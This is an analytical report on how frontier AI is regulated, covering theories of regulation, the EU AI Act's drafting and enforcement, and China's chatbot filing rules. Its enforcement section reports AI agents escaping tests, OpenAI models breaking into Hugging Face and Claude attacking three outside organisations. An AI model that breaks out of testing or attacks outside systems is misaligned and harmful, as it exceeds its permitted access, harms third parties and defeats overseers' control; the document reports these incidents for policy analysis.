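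Among the players who must agree to a change, the one closest to the status quo limits how far policy can move. Adding players whose positions lie between those of the others does not change that limit. The Senate has a 60-vote requirement, so the sixtieth most favourable senator matters more than the fifty-first. Because Congress can override a president's veto, the size of a majority matters as well as who holds it.

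The same logic makes existing laws hard to repeal. Repealing the AI Act, for example, would need the agreement of all three EU institutions. Tsebelis also argued that officials and judges have more freedom when legislators find it hard to overrule them, which would give the AI Office some discretion.

According to Tsebelis's theory, a law should pass once every veto player prefers it to the status quo, but members of Congress might still neglect it under Mayhew's theory because they have already been rewarded for supporting it.

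### Beijing: slow bargaining and sudden crackdowns

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects such as the Three Gorges dam, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that ministries and provinces below the top leaders share authority, and that bodies of equal rank cannot give each other orders. Policy comes out of long bargaining, often as a compromise. Political scientists call this "fragmented authoritarianism". The findings challenge a common assumption among outsiders that an authoritarian government can regulate whatever it likes.

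The generative AI rules of 2023 fit this description, since seven agencies signed them after the CAC had softened its draft, although they took only three months. A broad AI law would affect more ministries, so the theory predicts that it would move slowly and lose its strictest provisions.

Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a more volatile pattern in *High Wire* (2024). Chinese leaders want growth and leave technology companies largely alone, and agencies hesitate to act without a signal from them. When problems pile up and the leaders lose patience, agencies compete to show zeal and regulate too harshly. The economy suffers, and the leaders ease off. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, and five months later they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. By 2022, leaders were again promising to support the sector.

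For frontier AI, Zhang's account implies a long lenient period followed by an abrupt crackdown, probably after an accident or a political scare. It is compatible with Lieberthal and Oksenberg's account, because the bargaining they describe takes place below the leadership and a clear order from the top can end it. Without such an order, Zhang would expect continued leniency, while Lieberthal and Oksenberg would expect slow, piecemeal rules.

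### Where the theories conflict

The theories disagree most sharply about whether companies want regulation. Stigler expects them to seek it. In Majone's account, the Commission extends its power by imposing costs on companies, so they should resist. Yet his own history includes industries that supported regulation. European chemical companies backed Community rules because they preferred one set of rules to a dozen national ones. American carmakers opposed federal emission standards in the early 1960s but accepted them in mid-1965, provided that an agency set the standards and that these overrode any state standards stricter than California's.

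A company may thus prefer no rule to one federal rule, and one federal rule to fifty state rules. AI developers' support for a federal law that overrides state laws therefore cannot, on its own, show whether they are capturing the regulator or avoiding a patchwork of state laws. Better evidence would be their support for a federal law that let stricter state laws stand, or a federal law clearly weaker than the state laws it replaced.

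Capture theory also risks explaining every outcome, because industry influence can be used to explain both why a law passes and why none does. Stigler said his theory could even explain regulations that burden the industry. The table therefore gives, for each theory, an observation that would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction about frontier AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Market failure | Governments facing the same severe harms adopt similar binding rules | Large differences that last for years |
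| Majone: rules in place of money | The Commission seeks more power over developers and keeps enforcement for itself | The Commission gives up frontier powers when neither Parliament nor the member states ask it to |
| Bradford: the Brussels effect | Developers apply the EU's safety standards worldwide | Developers make separate European versions or keep their best models out of Europe |
| Stigler and Olson: capture | Rules protect the largest developers, or those developers block them | A rule that costs the largest developers most becomes law against their united opposition |
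| Ball: many lobbies, one regulator | A central AI regulator drifts from severe harm to protecting professions | Such a regulator keeps to severe harm for years despite the lobbying |
| Laufer and colleagues: backfiring | Developers favour weak rules on uses alone, and do less safety work under them | Developers oppose such rules, or do as much safety work after one takes effect |
| Mayhew: re-election | Congress produces many bills and hearings but few laws | Congress passes a frontier law that brings its members little credit or attention |
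| Tsebelis: veto players | No law passes until every veto player prefers it to the status quo | A bill dies although the House, 60 senators and the president all want it |
| Lieberthal and Oksenberg: fragmented authority | A broad Chinese AI law moves slowly and gets weaker | A strict, broad law passes quickly without pressure from the top leaders |
| Zhang: swings | Beijing is lenient for a long time, then cracks down abruptly, then eases off | Beijing tightens its frontier rules steadily, without a crisis |

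## Why did the EU bind the makers of the most capable models first?

The Commission did not originally plan to regulate frontier models. Its proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI by use and adapted its checks from EU product-safety law, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to test and document it before sale, roughly as a lift manufacturer does. A general model has many possible uses, so it did not fit this scheme. National governments and the European Parliament later added rules for general models, and three governments then tried to remove most of them.

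### General models enter the draft before ChatGPT

The presidency of the Council rotates among national governments every six months, and the government holding it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia, which held it in November 2021, proposed leaving general models out of the law. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the key sentence, under which selling a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. All the duties would have fallen on whoever adapted the system for a high-risk use.

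France took the opposite position six months later. Its text of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk product. Providers would have had to manage risks, document the system and keep the documents for ten years. The text exempted small and medium-sized companies and any provider that in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions.

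The French text proposed bringing general models into the Act six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Its drafters said they wanted a "fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", and their articles contain nothing about biological weapons or loss of control. Suppose a German company with 100 employees builds a hiring tool on an American model. Under the original proposal, the German company would have to answer for training data it has never seen. The French articles would have made the American supplier do part of the compliance work.

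The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 was weaker than the French text. According to the press release, *Council of EU* (2022), the requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted a further legal act.

ChatGPT was already famous when Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Parliament had added an Article 28b on "foundation models". Inside Privacy quotes its definition, which covers models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The article's duties applied to the model itself, before anyone had built a product on it. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*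 (2023) notes that these duties fell on the models' developers, not on their users. This was the decisive step towards a frontier rule, although Parliament did not yet single out the most capable models.

### European companies push back

Soon afterwards, well over 100 people, most of them European executives, signed an open letter titled *Artificial Intelligence*, warning that Parliament's rules would drive companies and investors out of Europe. The signatories included the chief executives of Siemens and Renault, the chairman of Airbus and all three founders of Mistral AI, a new French developer.

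The signatories accepted some regulation. They wrote that developers should have to test new models for safety before introducing them, and that the law should state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU body working in dialogue with industry. The final Act came fairly close to that.

Trade associations went further. In *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), 15 of them, led by the technology association CCIA Europe, asked that any rules on general models cover only high-risk applications "and not the underlying technology as such". Laufer and colleagues' model, combined with Stigler's theory, would predict this of developers. It is harder to explain why Siemens and Renault took the same side, since companies that build on other people's models stood to gain if suppliers had to share the work. Perhaps they feared that suppliers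 would pass on the cost or keep models out of Europe.

Industry had plenty of access to EU policymakers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to see policymakers. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and a count of meetings does not show what changed as a result.

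In the autumn Spain, which then held the presidency, suggested stricter rules for "high-impact" models only. Agence Europe reported that France and Germany objected because they wanted the law's requirements to depend on the risk of each AI system. On 18 November they and Italy proposed an alternative. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology. It opposed a two-tier scheme and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only compulsory element was a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could set up penalties only if an authority repeatedly saw uncorrected breaches, and only after a further impact assessment.

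*Miles Apart* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, found that this paper had fewer provisions on foundation models than any other proposal it compared, even the White House executive order of that autumn.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called the new position a U-turn made under pressure from domestic AI companies. That explanation fits France, home of Mistral, and Germany, home of Aleph Alpha, better than Italy, which had no developer of similar standing. The French and German business federations also backed the paper, according to the Hermes Center's *Don't Spy EU*.

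"U-turn" is only partly right for France. The French text of 2022, written before Mistral existed, also tied general models to high-risk uses, and it exempted small companies. Both French positions would have spared a French start-up. But in 2022 France wanted binding requirements for larger providers, and in 2023 it wanted model cards without penalties.

France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35% of it can block a law in the Council, so the three needed one ally. They did not block the Act. Blocking it would also have stopped the rules on uses of AI, which the three said they had welcomed from the beginning, and Parliament, which had just voted for duties on models, would have had to approve any text that left them out.

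### Three weeks of drafts

The Commission kept the talks going with a compromise that weakened the rules but kept the tiers, according to Taylor Wessing. On 28 November, the Council Presidency presented a version to national ambassadors in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The next surviving draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dates from 6 December, just before the final negotiations.

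| | Three governments, 18 November | Council Presidency, 28 November | Compromise text, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra duties for the strongest models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute threshold | None | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Who must evaluate the model | Nobody; a model card would report such tests | Every provider | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | An example of what a model card might report | Not listed | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
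| How the Commission could change the threshold | Not applicable | Implementing act | Delegated act |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The last row concerns the Commission's power, which is greater under delegated acts than under implementing acts. A committee of national officials oversees the Commission when it adopts an implementing act. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, and Parliament or the Council can only object. The Presidency had told the ambassadors that it meant to insist on implementing acts but might have to give way to Parliament.

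Under the terms being negotiated on 28 November, a model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations, with few business users, would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk. Eight days later it would have been, and its developer would have had to meet every extra duty. The developer of a model trained on 5 × 10^24 operations, however, would no longer have been legally required to evaluate it. The negotiators were placing more of the burden on a few companies with very large computing budgets.

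After 36 hours of talks, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 that kept the two tiers and the 10^25 threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the largest technology companies had "captured" the process. The drafts support part of that conclusion. Industry got lighter duties for ordinary models, an exemption for many open-source ones, and codes as a way to comply. But opponents of a two-tier law failed to stop it, and it included penalties and a threshold ten times lower than the Council Presidency had offered. Stigler's theory predicts that large companies will get the rules they want, but here they did so only in the lower tier.

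### What a developer has to do

Suppose an American company plans to train a language model using 3 × 10^25 operations and sell it in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, so this one would qualify.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. Under *Article 52*, the company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, it adds the model to a public list. Article 54 also requires a company based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

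Then come the duties that apply to every provider, large or small. Under *Article 53*, also on the European Commission's site, the company must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors and publishers who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
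- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two items but not from the copyright policy or the summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

*Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds duties for frontier models. The company must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using it. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

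These duties are broad. Nobody has to approve the model before release, and Article 55 does not define how much risk is too much. The threshold may also change, since the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

The Act lets providers show that they comply by following a code of practice until European standards exist. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code. The chairs of its safety chapter say on the Future of Life Institute's site that the drafting took about nine months. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the third, "Safety and Security", covers only models with systemic risk.

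That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises measure by measure, turns Article 55 into a sequence:

1. The company writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept, and gives it to the AI Office.
2. For each model, it examines at least the four risks that the Code names, from CBRN weapons to harmful manipulation.
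3. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and usually brings in outside evaluators.
4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model.
5. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the release acceptable.
6. After release it keeps monitoring the model. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for some other harms.

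The fourth step is the weak point, because the company measures its model against limits it chose itself. A lenient limit stands unless the AI Office challenges it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta must still comply with the Act and find its own way to demonstrate that it does.

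A company's signature is weak evidence that it welcomed the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory had made the opposite complaint, that the largest companies had pressed the Commission into weakening the Code, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

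Mistral signed the Code in 2025, including the safety chapter, although its founders had warned two years earlier that such rules would drive developers abroad. xAI also accepted that chapter, but Meta did not. The letter had asked for broad principles and for industry to help work out the details, which is a fair description of the Code.

### Which explanation fits the drafts?

The EU's legal powers allowed it to legislate on AI and shaped how it did so, but they cannot explain why it went on to regulate general models. The EU can harmonise national rules that would otherwise split its internal market, whereas national security remains with the member states. Article 1 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the Act's purpose as improving "the functioning of the internal market", and the Act accordingly treats a frontier model as something a company puts on the market. However,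 the 2021 proposal for the Act rested on the same power and barely touched general models.

The low cost to European companies explains more. Most of the companies above the threshold are American, and the governments that resisted hardest included the two with developers of their own to protect. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 Mistral was close to being Europe's only contender, after well-funded start-ups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models. The French argument of 2022 was also partly about cost, since it meant moving work from European customers to their mostly foreign suppliers. But the EU was willing to burden its own companies too. The same law included rules on high-risk uses that fall on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. The EU treated the two sets of rules differently in 2026, when it postponed many of the high-risk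 rules and left the frontier duties on schedule.

Officials said they wanted to set a world standard. The Presidency told the ambassadors that the AI Office would become "an international reference point" because it would be the first body anywhere with powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models. It was trying to persuade governments whose votes it needed. France, Germany and Italy also wanted influence abroad, but they thought binding rules would hinder the European companies they wanted to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". The wish for influence abroad is compatible with either policy, so it explains little by itself.

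The drafting history also complicates Majone's view that the Commission regulates in order to grow. The Commission left general models almost untouched in 2021. The Council added them to the Act, and Parliament aimed the rules at the models themselves. In November 2023 the Commission offered a text that saved the tiers. It ended up hosting the AI Office and holding the power to change the threshold, but others had started the dispute that led to these gains. In Majone's favour, the proposal left enforcement of the Act's other rules with national authorities and put the new body inside the Commission.

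Timing probably mattered as much as any of these motives. When ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political subject, the AI Act was already halfway through the legislative process, and Parliament had not yet voted, so it could add an article. Otherwise, supporters of frontier rules would have needed a new Commission proposal, and the European elections of June 2024 would have interrupted work on it.

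### Was safety an afterthought?

Sceptics can reply that the EU came to regulate frontier risk by accident. On their view, it wrote a product-safety law, ChatGPT embarrassed the drafters, and they added a chapter on models in the last weeks. The record supports much of this. The first duties on general models, in 2022, came from the Act's existing requirements for high-risk uses, such as risk management and documentation, and the compute threshold appeared only in the final phase of the talks. The drafts contain little evidence that Brussels acted because it feared catastrophe more than Washington or Beijing did.

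The rule came late, but it may still have been deliberate. The tiers were the most disputed part of the law in the last month of negotiations, and the negotiators lowered the threshold and made adversarial testing compulsory when they could have dropped both. An explanatory passage on systemic risk in the 6 December text names weapons, offensive hacking, failures of control and models that copy themselves. The drafters credited these concerns to "international approaches", so they were borrowing from a wider debate among governments. They listed discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy alongside these risks, without ranking them.

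## Will the European Commission use its powers?

The AI Act lets the Commission fine frontier developers, but only from 2 August 2026. Four months later, the Commission had taken only the mildest formal step, asking companies for information. It was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic for December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December.

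### From a request to a fine

The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission page. It keeps its formal powers, which come from *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act, for cases where talking is not enough.

The first formal step is a request for information. The Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. It must set a deadline in the request and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

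If the answers do not settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and the servers that host it, up to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests. Outside experts may run the tests, but the Commission must first consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

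The Commission can then require changes. Under Article 93 it may tell a developer to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, on appointing a representative in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it may tell the developer to reduce that risk. It may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for frontier models, so the Commission apparently has to test a model before it can use Article 93 to correct poor safety work. Testing takes engineers. Oddly, the article does not require an evaluation before the Commission takes a model off the market, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

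A developer can head off such orders by offering commitments during talks. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

The final step is a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €50 million up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

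If the Commission finds a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens any proceedings. In less urgent cases, it has five years after a breach to impose a fine, and each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

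### The first requests

The Commission almost certainly sent its first requests on Monday 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

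The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that they were in the US, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen said on 9 October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. Euractiv had counted more than 30 in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better.

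The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

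These were gentle requests. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for silence only if it ignores that one too. Virkkunen also told Euractiv that some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

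The Commission's follow-up questions were more pointed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model attacked three outside organisations. Bloomberg reported that in October the Commission asked both companies about these incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent further questions on Friday 6 November. The two reports may describe separate rounds of questions or the same one.

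In Lisbon, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

In October the Commission sent requests for information, which are not formally an investigation, although several news outlets described them as one, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

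### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act may not cover the two companies' incidents, because of the exemption for research and testing that also arose in the hospital example. Lawyers raised this doubt in October, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Four members of the European Parliament share it, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act. They complained that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

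A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply to a model during testing but does apply once the model escapes and affects the EU market, as the Commission says happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources described another route, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's case seems stronger for OpenAI's incident than it would be for some others. One of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A company that sells a model in Europe has to assess its risks, and a break-in during a test is evidence that the company assessed them badly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

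The companies could also challenge a fine on timing. Both breaches became public in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The Commission would have to persuade the Court that it can punish conduct from that period, or show that the failings continued after 2 August.

### Why Brussels may hold back

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two days later a Commission official put the safety team at 38, the regulation and compliance team at 34, and the whole office at 145. In October AFP put the whole office at about 125. Whether it has 36 or 38 people, the safety team has fewer than four for each of the ten or so companies that received safety questions.

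The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. If it got them all and assigned them to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Recruiting may also be hard, because AI companies want to hire the same specialists.

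The Commission also depends on American developers and the American government for access to models. The EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but these are useful only if it can obtain the models.

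Europe's dependence on American models also weakens the Commission's threat to take a model off the market. European companies build products on these models, so a withdrawal would hurt them as well as the developer. A fine or a binding commitment to test more carefully would not have this side effect.

President Trump makes either riskier. In July, after Brussels announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large online platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Four to five weeks later the Commission sent its first AI requests, including to American companies. The threats have therefore not stopped the first steps, though they may still affect the size of a fine or the timing of a decision. Bloomberg reported that the proceedings could slip from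 December to January but did not give a reason.

The competitiveness agenda, the EU's drive to cut the cost of regulation for companies, has had a more visible effect. The EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable for harm. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the deadlines for high-risk uses. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring (16 months later than planned) and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (a year later). The Commission had justified the delay partly on the grounds that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply.

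The Omnibus did not weaken the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The amended Act also puts the AI Office in sole charge of AI products whose maker trained the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect premises and interview people in such cases. This supports Majone's view of the Commission. The same package gave companies more time to comply with rules that mostly national authorities enforce, while keeping or extending the Commission's own powers. This pattern also fits the simpler explanation that Brussels was sparing European companies, which bear much of the cost of the high-risk rules.

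### Why Brussels may act

The Commission has outside help from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which gives the office grounds to evaluate it, and can ask the Commission to request information. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without first inviting applications, so the panel can make up for some of the missing staff. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October and discussed the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico reported that the questions to companies on safety, outside evaluation and monitoring followed the panel's advice.

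Others can report possible breaches to the Commission. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A complaint from one of these companies does not prove a breach, but the office would find it awkward to ignore a complaint backed by good evidence.

Campaigners want the Commission to move quickly. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would fall just within them.

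The Commission has also made promises that would be embarrassing to break. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Europeans in October that they could "feel safe at home" because of its safeguards. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If an AI agent attacked a European hospital next year, journalists would ask what the Commission had done with its powers.

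Technological sovereignty, the wish to depend less on foreign technology, is a weaker motive for enforcement than it may seem. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the most important thing was to speed up the development of European models, and a fine on OpenAI would do little to help with that. A fine would show that foreign companies must obey European rules in Europe, but the Commission would be freer to enforce those rules if European companies had an alternative to switch to.

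Formal proceedings against the two companies therefore look likely. A withdrawal would require a much stronger case than what is public so far, and binding commitments seem the most probable result. They would let the Commission claim a success without a long court fight over the research exemption, and a company would probably prefer them to a fine. They would disappoint campaigners who want the Commission to show that it will punish breaches.

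### Have American labs changed their conduct outside Europe?

Bradford's theory predicts that developers will apply the EU's safety standards worldwide. The Commission's AI Office says it has held dialogues with developers since 2025 "to improve their practices", and officials told AFP that the rules had forced companies to hand over information. Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders cannot check whether any company changed how it tests or releases models.

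The clearest change is in what the companies tell the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it on their incidents before it could fine them, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express on 31 July. Outside Europe, the companies also told the public, but they had other reasons to do so. Hugging Face, an American victim, had its own interest in the facts, and California's frontier AI law also requires incident reports.

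The labs were already doing much of what the Act's safety duties require before the Act became law. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies for testing their models for dangerous abilities, and the experts who wrote the Code drew on such practices. A company that tests in 2026 whether its model can help with biological weapons may be obeying Article 55, following its own policy, or both.

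The duty to publish a summary of training data is a better test of the Act's influence, because developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep that information private. The Act has done poorly on this test. Euractiv reported that a year after the duty took effect, many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none, and the Commission had to write to about 20 companies. Developers who neglect a rule inside Europe are unlikely to adopt it elsewhere for convenience.

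The summer's breaches are also evidence against a strong effect. Both companies had signed the Code, and the Act's duties had applied for almost a year, but any changes the Act had made to their testing did not stop their agents from escaping.

Outside evaluation may provide better evidence in 2027. If a developer follows the Commission's guidance when it evaluates a model, customers in other countries benefit too. But the White House accord of September 2026 also commits six companies to outside audits, so Brussels and Washington will both be able to claim credit if evaluations improve. The Commission could strengthen its claim by publishing its guidance, because outsiders could then see whether companies use European methods on models they do not sell in Europe.

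## What has China made binding, and what has it left as guidance?

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first get approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Neither the EU nor the United States requires such approval for AI models. But the CAC mostly checks what the chatbot writes. Beijing has so far issued mainly guidance on dangerous abilities, and its first mandatory safety standard for AI agents is still in draft.

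### From the Cybersecurity Law down

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking Chinese instrument with a general provision on AI. Its amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* summarises the AI provision as support for basic research, better ethics rules, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. These tasks all fall to the state, and the provision sets no specific requirements for developers to meet before training or releasing a model. The law's general network security duties do bind AI companies. The amendments raised the top fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), for breaches as serious as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure.

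The State Council's regulations on network data security, one rank lower, add a single article requiring companies that offer generative AI to manage the security of their training data.

Most of what developers must do comes from departmental measures. The first set, in force since March 2022, covers the recommendation algorithms that choose which news, videos or products people see. Companies must let users switch off personalisation and register their algorithms with the CAC. A second set took effect in January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other synthetic media. Providers must label such content and verify their users' identities.

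According to the Carnegie Endowment, platforms added a switch for turning off recommendations, but many provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The algorithm register mattered more in the long run because it gave CAC officials practice in dealing with AI companies, and they adapted it for chatbots.

The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. Providers must use lawful data and models, keep prohibited content out of the output, and follow "core socialist values". If illegal content appears, they must remove it, correct the model and report the matter.

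These measures do not apply to a model that a company builds or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could train the most capable model in the country and use it internally without having any obligations to the CAC under these measures.

In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments added measures on chatbots that imitate human personalities, such as AI companions. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that these services also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing.

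### How a chatbot gets through the filing

Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires an assessment and a filing from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice regulators have applied this to almost any chatbot open to the public. The standards committee TC260 set out the tests in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, published in 2024. A typical filing goes like this:

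1. The company checks its training data. It must drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Human reviewers then examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and has people judge the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable.
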